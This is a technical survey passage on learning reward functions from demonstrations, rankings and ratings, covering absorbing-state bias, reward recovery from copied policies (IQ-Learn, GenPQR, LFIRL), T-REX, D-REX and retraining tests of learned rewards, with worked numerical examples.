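| Mountain car, agent takes 1,000 steps, demonstration takes 253 | 104.3 | 76.9 | falls |
| Mountain car, agent takes 135 steps, demonstration takes 253 | 54.2 | 76.9 | rises |

Early in training, the constant moves in the right direction on both tasks, but once the mountain-car agent is faster than the demonstrator, the update starts to reward slowness. The actual reward network can avoid this by giving different states different rewards. In Tao and Cao's plot, the mountain-car reward is zero in most states and positive only near the hilltop. Discounting then favours speed, since a reward of 1 at the top is worth about 0.51 after 135 steps and 0.28 after 253.

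Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, analysed the same problem in adversarial imitation. Most implementations give zero reward after a run ends. GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so an agent can only lose reward by ending a run early. An alternative reward, log D, is never positive, so an agent can avoid penalties by ending the run early. AIRL's reward can have either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the agent's behaviour.

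Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while another policy goes back once from state 2 to state 1 before finishing. The best discriminator for this looping policy gives a reward of 0.69 for moving from 1 to 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal and 0 for going back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 1.78 and the loop has a return of 2.44. The discriminator correctly identifies the backward step as something the expert never does, but taking it still benefits the agent, which can then collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 again.

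Kostrikov and colleagues also replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, so the reward was constant and training used no demonstrations. On a simulated hopping robot, the policy still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behaviour cloning. On tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, the usual positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

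### Rewarding what happens after a run ends

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for the time after a run ends. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when it reaches a terminal state and then never leaves. An extra input to the discriminator is 1 in this state and 0 elsewhere. Demonstrations and agent runs both include it, so the discriminator can learn whether ending the run is something the expert does. If s_T is the last ordinary state and s_a the absorbing one, the return from s_T onwards becomes

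R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + …

A constant reward now gives every run the same return. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.995, the return is 200 whether the pole falls after 20 steps or after 716. To favour balancing, the network has to give the absorbing state a lower reward than states where the pole is up. On mountain car, it can give the absorbing state a higher reward, because experts reach it sooner. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

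The remedy requires changing the environment. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that it turns a finite-length task into an infinite one and needs extra code to add the absorbing states.

Choosing the sign of the reward is simpler if the engineer knows whether ending a run means success or failure. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes shifting a learned reward so that it is always negative, for manipulation tasks in which success ends the run. This doesn't work when a run can also end in failure. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that negative rewards then led to short runs with fewer successes, while positive rewards kept the agent going until the time limit in every environment tested. The neutral rewards it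 proposes led to slightly longer runs than negative rewards, but the agent completed the task.

Even the absorbing state doesn't make cart-pole a good test of reward learning. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, a learner can solve both cart-pole and mountain car by finding a single bit, the sign of the reward. The absorbing state only lets all algorithms exploit this information equally. The library therefore blocks GAIL and AIRL training by default on tasks whose runs vary in length.

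*DERAIL* (2020) tests directly for such bias with two tasks in which the agent can either end the run or continue until a time limit. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always favours long runs succeeds on the first and fails on the second. For cart-pole, an experimenter could keep the simulation running for 1,000 steps even after the pole falls. A constant reward would then give every run the same return, and a policy could learn to balance only if the reward network had learned to assign higher reward to states with the pole upright.

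## Recovering the reward from a learned policy or value function

Most of the methods described so far train a policy alongside the reward. A less computationally demanding approach first copies the demonstrator's policy, for example by behaviour cloning, and then calculates a reward that makes this policy optimal. Many rewards fit the policy equally well, so the calculation needs a rule for choosing among them.

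### Working backwards from a policy

In the maximum-entropy model, the action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, including the entropy bonuses for later choices. The state value V(s) also counts the bonus for the current choice, and equals log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)). With the noise level set to 1, the equations of maximum-entropy value iteration, now with discounting, connect these values to the reward r and the policy π:

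Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Rearranging the equation for Q gives the inversion formula:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

A learner that knows Q can therefore calculate V and then r without any reinforcement learning. A copied policy does not quite supply Q, because adding the same number to the Q-values of all actions in a state leaves their probabilities unchanged. Substituting log π + V for Q shows what is missing:

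r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The last two terms are the shaping ambiguity again, since V can be any function of the state.

Economists usually choose V by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the proof that this works to Magnac and Thesmar. If the anchor action a* earns zero, the formula becomes an equation for V alone:

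V(s) = −log π(a*|s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a*]

The learner can estimate how often the demonstrator takes the anchor action and where it leads, and the equation then has exactly one bounded solution. Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance used engine replacement as the anchor action.

### One policy, two rewards

A simplified version of the bus problem shows how much the anchor matters. An engine is either new or worn. Each month, an operator either keeps the engine, which makes it worn the next month, or replaces it with a new one. The operator replaces 10% of new engines and 50% of worn ones. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

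If replacing earns zero, then V(new) = ln 10 + 0.5 V(new), so V(new) is 4.61. Likewise, V(worn) = ln 2 + 0.5 × 4.61 = 3.00. The reward for keeping a new engine is then ln 0.9 + 4.61 − 0.5 × 3.00 = 3.00. Assuming instead that keeping earns zero gives a different reward:

| Action | Reward if replacing earns 0 | Reward if keeping earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a new engine | 3.00 | 0 |
| Replace a new engine | 0 | −1.90 |
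| Keep a worn engine | 0.80 | 0 |
| Replace a worn engine | 0 | 0.29 |

Both rewards reproduce the operator's choices exactly, but they predict different responses to a change. Suppose a better lubricant stops wear, so that an engine stays in its current condition until someone replaces it. The operator would then replace 62% of worn engines under the left-hand reward and 46% under the right-hand one.

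Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. This holds for fitting the policy, but if the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, predictions about new conditions can still be wrong. An error that is the same in every state only adds a constant to all rewards, so replacement is a good anchor if it costs the same for new and worn engines, even if nobody knows the cost. Keeping the engine is a poor anchor because a worn engine probably costs more to run.

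### IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train a single network to represent Q. Each Q implies exactly one reward, r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], so the learner can search over Q-functions instead of alternating between rewards and policies. One version maximises

E_demo[r_Q(s, a) − r_Q(s, a)²/(4α)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

where s₀ is the start state and a larger α means a weaker penalty on large rewards.

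Kang shows that without the squared penalty, this objective equals the average log-probability of the demonstrated actions, which is what behaviour cloning maximises. Adding any function of the state to Q leaves this log-probability unchanged, so only the penalty determines V. The penalty pushes the learned rewards on the demonstrated actions to be small, whether or not the demonstrator's true rewards are small.

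In the bus example, suppose that every run starts with a new engine and that the penalty is too weak to affect the fit to the policy. The objective then selects rewards of 0.14 for keeping a new engine, −1.84 for replacing it, −0.01 for keeping a worn engine and 0.21 for replacing it. These are close to the rewards we would get by assuming that keeping earns zero. After discounting, keeping makes up three quarters of the operator's choices, so the penalty pushes its reward towards zero most strongly. If it would be better to fix the reward for replacement instead, IQ-Learn recovers the wrong reward even though it copies the policy perfectly.

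IQ-Learn is a strong imitation method. Trained on one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, its policy scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. But these scores measure the policy trained with Q, so they are not evidence about the recovered reward.

Garg and colleagues compute the reward for a recorded step as Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where s′ is the recorded next state. Averaged over possible next states, this equals r_Q(s, a). They acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to transfer. They also describe a state-only variant that does not need the expert's actions.

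When actions are continuous, such as joint torques, the sum in the formula for V becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute. IQ-Learn then trains a separate policy alongside Q, so training again alternates between two networks, but their objectives aren't opposed as they are in adversarial training.

### GenPQR

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* introduces Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward (GenPQR), which separates copying the policy from choosing V. If the anchor action a* earns zero, the method has three steps:

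1. A classifier learns to predict the demonstrator's action, which gives an estimate of log π(a|s).
2. A regression model learns an auxiliary value function, Q*(s, a) = log π(a|s) + γE[Q*(s′, a*)]. This is the value of taking action a and the anchor action ever after, if each step earned log π. The algorithm starts with Q* at zero, computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition, fits the regression to the results, and repeats.
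3. The reward is r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a*).

In the bus example with replacement as the anchor, Q* is −1.603 for keeping a new engine and −4.605 for replacing it. The difference is 3.002, which matches the table.

The anchor can vary between states, and GenPQR also accepts other normalisations. An engineer can fix the average reward over all actions in each state, or estimate that average from a separate dataset of outcomes. In medicine, for example, this dataset could be records of how patients fared under standard care.

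The paper proves a bound on the error in the recovered reward:

reward error ≤ √C × [error in Q* + (1 + γ√K/(1 − γ)) × error in log π]

All errors are root-mean-square averages over the distribution that the recorded data come from. C is 1 divided by the demonstrator's lowest probability of taking the anchor action in any state. K is C multiplied by two factors, each at least 1, that measure how well the data cover the states the anchor action leads to.

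With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the error in log π by at least 100. If the demonstrator takes the anchor action only 1% of the time in some state, C is 100 and the multiplier is at least 9,910. This is a worst case, but it is a reason to choose an anchor action that is common in the data.

The experiments compared GenPQR with an earlier method, DeepPQR, on a simulated problem with five actions and a known anchor. DeepPQR estimates part of the value function only from steps where the demonstrator took the anchor action, and GenPQR's advantage was largest when those steps were scarce. With 200 trajectories and the anchor action in 16% of steps, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and the anchor action in 25% of steps, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70.

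With 1,000 trajectories, behaviour cloning copied the policy more accurately than AIRL did, and using it in GenPQR reduced the reward error from 0.63 to 0.37. Replacing the neural network in the regression step with boosted decision trees raised the error to 1.07 with either policy estimate. In these experiments, the demonstrator followed the maximum-entropy model and the anchor's assumed reward was correct, so the results do not show how GenPQR performs when either assumption fails.

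*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) instead fits a single Q-function to both the demonstrator's choices and the anchor equation. When the data contain only one next state for each step, the squared error in this equation includes γ² times the variance of V(s′), which favours value functions that vary little between possible next states. If s′ is equally likely to have a value of 0 or 10 and γ is 0.9, even the correct Q has an average squared error of 20.25. The method estimates this variance term and removes it.

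### LFIRL

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, designed a method, LFIRL, for continuous actions. It starts from a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. This network also estimates the score, which is the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action and points towards actions the expert is more likely to take. Since V(s) does not depend on the action, the score equals the action gradient of Q. LFIRL uses it in three stages:

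1. A Q-network learns to match its action gradient to the score. A further loss term keeps the Q-value of each expert action at least a set margin above those of slightly altered actions. A second network then learns the corresponding V.
2. Matching gradients leaves an unknown offset b(s) in each state. A third network learns this offset by minimising the squares of the rewards implied by the inversion formula and of the offset itself. The training also pushes Q + b to zero in absorbing states, where the reward is zero by definition. LFIRL then fits V again.
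3. A reward network learns to output Q(s, a) − γV(s′), after clipping extreme values.

The absorbing states fix the offset only where a run ends. Elsewhere, LFIRL sets the offset mainly by penalizing large rewards, as IQ-Learn does, so the recovered reward is again one of many that fit the demonstrations. Squaring an implied reward computed from a single next state also adds the variance term that Kang describes, unless each action has only one possible result.

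Chen and colleagues tested LFIRL without the offset, and performance fell on every task they compared: mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand turning a pen, and pushing a T-shaped block. In the mazes and the kitchen, they measured performance by training new policies on the reward in the original environment. In theory, the offset makes no difference there because it only shapes the reward. The drop may come from the clipping, errors in the networks, or offsets that are not zero where runs end.

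Performance also fell when Chen and colleagues used half and then a quarter of the demonstrations. They explain that the Q-network learns from small regions around the expert's actions, so fewer demonstrations leave larger gaps between these regions. The full datasets contained 2,000 demonstrations for each maze, 200 each for the pen and block tasks, and 19 for the kitchen.

LFIRL trains each network once instead of alternating between reward and policy, which makes it faster than the other methods they tested:

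| Task | LFIRL | AIRL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest maze | 0.43 hours | 1.38 hours | 6.88 hours |
| Largest maze | 1.80 hours | 6.88 hours | 10.88 hours |
| Kitchen | 1.87 hours | 9.55 hours | 13.72 hours |

These times include training the diffusion policy. The smallest maze took 0.28 hours when that policy was already trained. However, getting a policy optimised for LFIRL's reward still requires running reinforcement learning afterwards, whereas AIRL and IQ-Learn train a policy as they learn the reward. LFIRL also needs a second dataset, recorded while a reference policy, such as one that acts randomly, controls the agent.

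The reference policy is another assumption. If people tend towards small movements regardless of the task, the learner should not treat that habit as part of the reward. LFIRL therefore subtracts the reference policy's score from the expert's before matching gradients. In simulated walking and swimming, replacing a uniform reference with a Gaussian one lowered the final policy's performance on two tasks and raised it on a third. Chen and colleagues note that demonstrations alone cannot separate an unknown reference policy from the reward.

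LFIRL is also sensitive to its margin. In the smallest maze, the success rate was 98% with a margin of 1, but 57% with 0.5 and 61% with 2. Without a true measure of success, an engineer would have no obvious way to find the right margin.

### Errors in the copied policy

A policy can be accurate enough for imitation and still give a badly wrong reward. Suppose the classifier estimates that the bus operator replaces 1% of new engines instead of 10%. The copied policy still keeps most new engines, as the operator does. But with replacement as the anchor, the reward for keeping a new engine rises from 3.00 to 6.55. The reward for keeping a worn engine also rises, from 0.80 to 1.96, even though the classifier was right about worn engines. This happens because the error about new engines affects the reward for worn ones through V.

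The formula uses logarithms, so it is most sensitive to rare actions, such as an expert's mistakes. Clipping very small probabilities keeps the rewards finite, but the threshold then determines how bad a mistake appears.

In states far from any data, the networks still output a policy and values, and the inversion formula turns these extrapolated outputs into rewards. Adversarial methods run their policy in the environment, so they can correct the reward in some of the states it reaches. GenPQR and LFIRL cannot do this because they work from fixed datasets. The online version of IQ-Learn reduces the problem by collecting half its training data with its own policy.

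The recovered reward also normally depends on the action, so it cannot score recordings that contain only states. In the bus example, no state-only reward can explain the operator's behavior. Each action leads to the same next state whether the engine is new or worn, so a state-only reward would make the operator replace new and worn engines equally often. A state-only method such as AIRL would fit this operator badly, which could at least reveal a problem. With the inversion formula, there is no such warning sign, even if the policy's apparent preferences between actions are only classifier errors.

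## Training on ranked and deliberately worsened trajectories

An expert who always succeeds never shows which failures are worse than others, so perfect demonstrations cannot rule out the reward that ranks crashing above staying parked in the driving example. A single comparison that ranks the parked car above the crashed one is enough to rule it out. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove that ranked trajectories can distinguish a bad policy from a far worse one when a reward fitted to the expert alone would give both the same return.

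Several methods train the reward network on trajectories of different quality. Either people rank the trajectories, or the ranking follows from an assumption about how they were produced.

### T-REX and the pairwise loss

Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, trains a network to predict which of two clips comes from the better run. If R(A) and R(B) are the summed rewards of the clips, then

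P(B is better) = exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(A) − R(B))]

This is a logistic function of the difference between the sums. If R(B) is 2 and R(A) is 1, the probability is 0.73. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the higher-ranked clip, so it is 0.31 if B ranks higher and 1.31 if A does. Training raises the rewards in the higher-ranked clip and lowers those in the other. The gradient is proportional to the probability given to the lower-ranked clip, so pairs that the network misjudges have the most influence.

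A reward of zero everywhere gives each clip in a pair a 0.5 probability of being ranked higher, so it cannot fit any ranking. Neither can any other constant reward if the clips are equally long, because it adds the same amount to both sums. For the same reason, the loss cannot determine what constant to add to a good reward, and that constant matters when runs can end early.

The formula also follows from the maximum-entropy model. With λ = 1, it is the probability that the demonstrator produced B, given that they produced either A or B. Comparing two clips avoids computing Z, the sum over all possible trajectories, so fitting the reward doesn't require a policy or access to the environment.

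### T-REX's results

Brown, Goo and colleagues first tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forwards. They saved copies of a policy at regular intervals while it trained on the true reward, recorded a 1,000-step run from each copy, and ranked the runs by true return. To see whether T-REX could improve on poor demonstrations, they gave it only the worst runs. They trained five reward networks on 5,000 random pairs of 50-step clips, giving each clip the rank of the run it came from. Each network had three layers of 256 units and took only states as input.

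New policies then trained on the average of the five rewards plus the environment's standard penalty on joint torques. This penalty is part of the true reward, but it did not make the robots move forwards by itself. The table gives the distance travelled:

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
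| Half-cheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

Brown and colleagues also compared predicted and true returns on trajectories much better than any in the training data. The two had a strong positive correlation for the half-cheetah and the hopper, and a weaker one for the ant, which fits the poor policy in the last row.

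T-REX learned to play eight Atari games from 12 ranked demonstrations per game, with the score hidden from the network. It beat the best demonstration on seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score on four. These figures come from the best of three training runs, chosen by true score.

Predicted returns tracked true returns well on five games. On Pong, the network learned to assign higher reward to long games without a clear winner. On Hero, a maze game with several objectives, the policy scored 0, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration. A high score, however, is weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate. Q\*bert's learned reward also predicted returns poorly, yet the policy scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800, because it found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration contained.

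T-REX, trained on demonstrations by human novices, beat the best player on three of five games. It failed on Ms Pacman and on Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0.

### Errors in the ranking

On the hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairwise rankings. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari runs, collecting six judgements per pair and using the majority judgement as the label. These labels matched the true ranking for 59% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games, including Beam Rider, where only 63% of the labels were correct. But on Enduro, where 59% were correct, the score fell from 587 to almost 0.

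When the simulated robots' runs were ranked by when the learner produced them, on the assumption that later runs were better, the results were in most cases comparable to those from the true ranking. Nobody has to judge the runs, but this method requires recordings of a learner improving.

### D-REX: ranking by added noise

Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), the method of Brown, Goo and Niekum, makes its own worse trajectories:

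1. Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's policy, which requires recorded actions.
2. The copied policy acts in the environment, but takes a random action with probability ε. The experimenters repeat this for several values of ε.
3. Every run with less noise ranks above every run with more.
4. A reward network trains on these rankings with T-REX's loss, and a new policy trains on the reward.

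The simulated-robot experiments added noise to a policy copied from a single demonstration, using 20 noise levels with five runs at each. The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise means worse behaviour. In plots for two robots and seven Atari games, the copied policy's average score did fall almost steadily as noise increased.

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. To check that the network had learned more than a bonus for survival, Brown and colleagues trained other policies on a constant reward of 1 per step:

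| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −10 | −5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

Agents trained with the constant reward outscored the best demonstration on three games without using any demonstrations, so D-REX's success on those games is weak evidence of reward learning. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because an agent can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing, so it can collect a constant reward without playing well.

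### Where the noise assumption fails

A little noise can improve a policy. In Breakout, the player must release a new ball after losing one, and a copied policy without noise may never do so. Brown and colleagues therefore set the lowest noise level for Atari at 2%. They also found that policies sometimes stayed at the start screen collecting small rewards. To prevent this, they added four runs per game in which the agent does nothing, and ranked them last. This ranking relies on human knowledge about the task, and it would be wrong where doing nothing is the safest choice.

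Adding noise also cannot reveal a mistake that the demonstrator makes consistently. If a driver always takes an unnecessary detour, the detour is most common in the runs with the least noise, so the network learns to reward it.

The theoretical support for the assumption is limited. Brown and colleagues show that the expected number of suboptimal actions rises with ε if each state has one optimal action and the copied policy is equally likely to choose it in every state. But the number of mistakes doesn't determine how much reward is lost, because one wrong turn near a cliff can do more harm than many on an open road.

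Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, criticise D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels. With three levels, D-REX's loss places the middle return halfway between the other two, whether the middle level is 1% or 50% noise. On the ten tasks they tested, performance instead followed an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness varied by task.

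Their own method, SSRR, first runs AIRL to obtain a rough reward and a policy. It adds noise to the policy, fits an S-shaped curve to the returns under the rough reward, and trains a new network to reproduce the curve's values. They also developed Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise during AIRL training so that the rough reward covers worse behaviour. The table shows how closely the learned returns correlated with the true ones:

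| Robot | D-REX, cloned policy | SSRR, cloned policy | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

On the hopper, most of the improvement came from better trajectories, since both methods failed with the cloned policy. On the ant, the improvement came from the S-shaped curve, but only with trajectories from Noisy-AIRL.

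Policies trained on SSRR's rewards earned 1.8 to 2.1 times as much true return as those trained on D-REX's. However, Chen and colleagues trained each policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

### Learning from failed demonstrations

Often the only available grades are success and failure. A failed run is ambiguous, because everything in it may be wrong or just one thing. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, address this by extending maximum causal entropy IRL with a reward that is a weighted sum of given features. Each feature's weight has two parts. One part makes the policy match the feature's average total in the successes. The other pushes the policy away from the failures:

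w_F = (μ_π − μ_F)/c

Here μ_π and μ_F are the feature's average totals under the current policy and in the failures, and c limits the failures' influence. Suppose the policy and the failed runs all reach the target, but the policy collides in 10% of runs and the failures in 90%. With c = 2, w_F is 0 for reaching the target and −0.4 for colliding, so the failures lower the reward for colliding but not for reaching the target. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes starting with a large c and shrinking it, so that the procedure finds good weights for the successes before it concentrates on the failures.

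Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. The reward learned from successes alone was flat around the obstacle, but adding failures produced a low reward there. The method also outperformed ordinary IRL when the failed runs reached the target before or after a collision.

The researchers then recorded 47 successful runs of a real robot moving among people and, for safety, staged 59 failures in a simulator. Because they had no true reward to score against, they fitted one reward to each set of runs, treated both as true, and generated new demonstrations from them. The results show that failures help when the demonstrators fit the maximum-entropy model, but they do not show how well the method explains real drivers. The experiments also used designed features, so they do not show how a neural network would learn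 from failures.

*TW-CRL* (2025) resolves the ambiguity with a stronger assumption, that the last state of every failed run is a trap to avoid. This is reasonable for a robot that falls into a hole, but if a robot runs out of time one step from the goal, the network would learn to avoid a state on the way to success.

### R4: learning from ratings

People can also rate runs one at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, train a reward network on such ratings with a method called R4. At each step, R4 draws one trajectory from each rating class, ranks the trajectories by learned return, and compares the ranks with the ratings:

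L = (1/n) Σ (predicted rank − rating)²

If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps and give no gradient, so R4 uses a smooth approximation.

An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), pushes the returns of all trajectories in a class towards the same value. This can exclude the rater's true reward, since two trajectories rated "good" need not be equally good. Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's loss is lowest for exactly those rewards that order every pair of trajectories from different classes correctly. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, the network can represent the rater's reward, and the smooth ranks are accurate enough. The guarantee covers only the rated trajectories and does not extend to their order within a class.

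If the ratings contain random errors, minimising the loss pushes each trajectory's rank towards its average rating. The trajectories stay in the correct order as long as better ones receive higher ratings on average. In one simulated task, R4 performed about as well with 80% of ratings shifted by one class as RbRL did with 10% shifted.

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL and three methods that learn from pairwise preferences, on six simulated movement tasks. On four of the tasks, R4 reached a significantly higher final return than every other method. They counted one rating as equal to one comparison in the feedback budget, although a comparison requires watching two clips. But the simulated ratings had up to 17 classes early in training, so each could carry about four times as much information as a two-way choice.

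For three tasks, they also measured how well the learned reward's ranking of trajectories agreed with the true one, on a scale from −1 to 1. PEBBLE is one of the preference-based methods:

| Task | R4 agreement | R4 return | PEBBLE agreement | PEBBLE return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 0.72 | 737 | 0.47 | 246 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.60 | 748 | 0.88 | 464 |
| Humanoid, standing | 0.63 | 537 | 0.35 | 30 |

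On the cheetah, PEBBLE's reward ranked trajectories better but produced a worse policy. The agreement scores are not strictly comparable because they were based on trajectories encountered during training, which may have differed between methods.

Eight people also rated clips of a robot arm and a hopper. They chose their own scales of 4 to 12 classes, and R4 trained on 100 ratings per person for each task. On the hopper, R4's policies earned an average true return of 1,410, compared with 724 for RbRL. Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

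### What the extra labels buy

Rankings and ratings train the network directly to give better trajectories higher returns, which is Tao and Cao's second requirement. Labelling can take little effort, because ranking 12 runs takes at most 66 comparisons and people can often recognise a better run without being able to write a reward function.

When the true reward is unknown, the labels have to provide the information about which trajectories are better. In most of the T-REX and R4 experiments, the labels came from the true reward itself, so these results show how well the methods work with almost perfect labels. Even in R4's study with human raters, the instructions described which behaviours were better, for example that several hops without a fall were better than a single hop.

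A label for a whole run also does not identify which states made it good, so the network may reward something that merely accompanies success, an error known as causal confusion. A ranking used for training cannot serve as an independent test of the reward.

If people can reliably tell good runs from bad ones, a few dozen human comparisons are a safer basis for a reward than D-REX's assumption that adding more noise to a policy makes its runs worse. Disagreement between raters can reveal unreliable labels, whereas D-REX gives every label the same weight, even where its assumption is false.

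## Training a new policy on the learned reward

Many of the results so far come from a policy trained alongside the reward. Such a policy can behave well even if the final reward is poor, because it learned from a sequence of rewards and researchers keep only the last one.

Suppose a robot has to walk down a corridor and through a door. Early in training, the reward rises along the corridor, so the policy learns to walk to the door. Once the policy's behavior in the corridor matches the demonstrations, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two, and the reward there becomes flat. The policy still walks to the door because it learned to do so earlier, but a new policy trained on the final reward would have no guidance until it reached the door by chance.

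Early IRL algorithms fully trained a policy for each candidate reward, but methods such as GAIL take only a small policy step between reward updates. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that this weakens any guarantee that the final reward can train a good policy. The final reward can also depend on when training stops. In an experiment in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, the discriminator's outputs varied widely as it continued to train, even though the policy had stopped changing.

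### The retraining test

In the retraining test, experimenters freeze the learned reward, train a new, randomly initialised policy on it, and examine how that policy behaves. In a benchmark, they can compare the true returns of the new and original policies. When the true reward is unknown, they need another measure of success, such as whether a ship reaches its destination.

The original policy can also make a reward look worse than it is. In the Arctic shipping experiments by Vaidheeswaran and colleagues, the policy learned alongside one reward reached only 4.2% of destinations, but new policies trained on that reward reached 59.2%.

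A new policy can fail because the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour or is too hard to optimise. Comparing the learned returns of the failed runs and the demonstrations helps distinguish these cases. If the failed runs score higher, the reward is wrong. If they score lower, the policy has not found the behaviour that the reward favours, and longer training might help.

Longer training can also expose a fault in the learned reward that a shorter test would miss. With a linear reward learned from the same shipping data, new policies reached up to 38.5% of destinations, but the rate fell to 17.5% with further training as the policies learned to loiter in areas with high reward.

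### More training for the original policy, worse results for the new one

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied rewards learned from comparisons of clips rather than from demonstrations. A simulated judge compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips of the half-cheetah, using the true reward and the same probability formula as T-REX. The clips came from a policy training on the learned reward.

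The experimenters varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps without changing the number of comparisons. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Training the original policy for longer improved it but lowered the true returns of the new policies.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward network overfitted to good behaviour. In an example dataset from the 8-million-step setting, most clips had high true returns, while one from the 1-million-step setting covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. A network trained mainly on good clips learns little about the clumsy movements that every new policy starts with. The effect did not appear in a ten-by-ten grid world, where new policies performed about as well after longer training.

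The same explanation could apply to IRL. Expert demonstrations contain almost no clumsy behaviour, so the network can learn about it only from the learner's own runs, which also improve during training.

### Averaging several reward networks

In a second grid world, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. The original policy usually stayed in the rewarding room, so the comparisons contained little information about the other room. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging hardly affected the original policies, so the difference between one network and five would not have shown up in their performance.

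The single networks gave some states in the unfamiliar room far too much reward, and a new policy could learn to visit those states. Averaging helps because separate networks tend to make different errors. For example, suppose 200 unvisited states have a true reward of 0 and the best familiar state has a reward of 2. If each network's errors in the unvisited states are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single network has a 99% chance of scoring at least one unvisited state above 2. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to less than 0.1%. Real networks trained on similar data share some errors, so averaging them helps less.

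### Repairs to adversarial rewards

Sapora and colleagues trained new policies on rewards learned from 100 expert trajectories per robot, using discriminators that took only states as input. On the ant, the new policy for the final reward had a negative true return. On the hopper, walker and humanoid, the new policies stopped improving before they reached the expert's level. These tests used the same environments as the demonstrations, so a change in dynamics cannot explain the failures.

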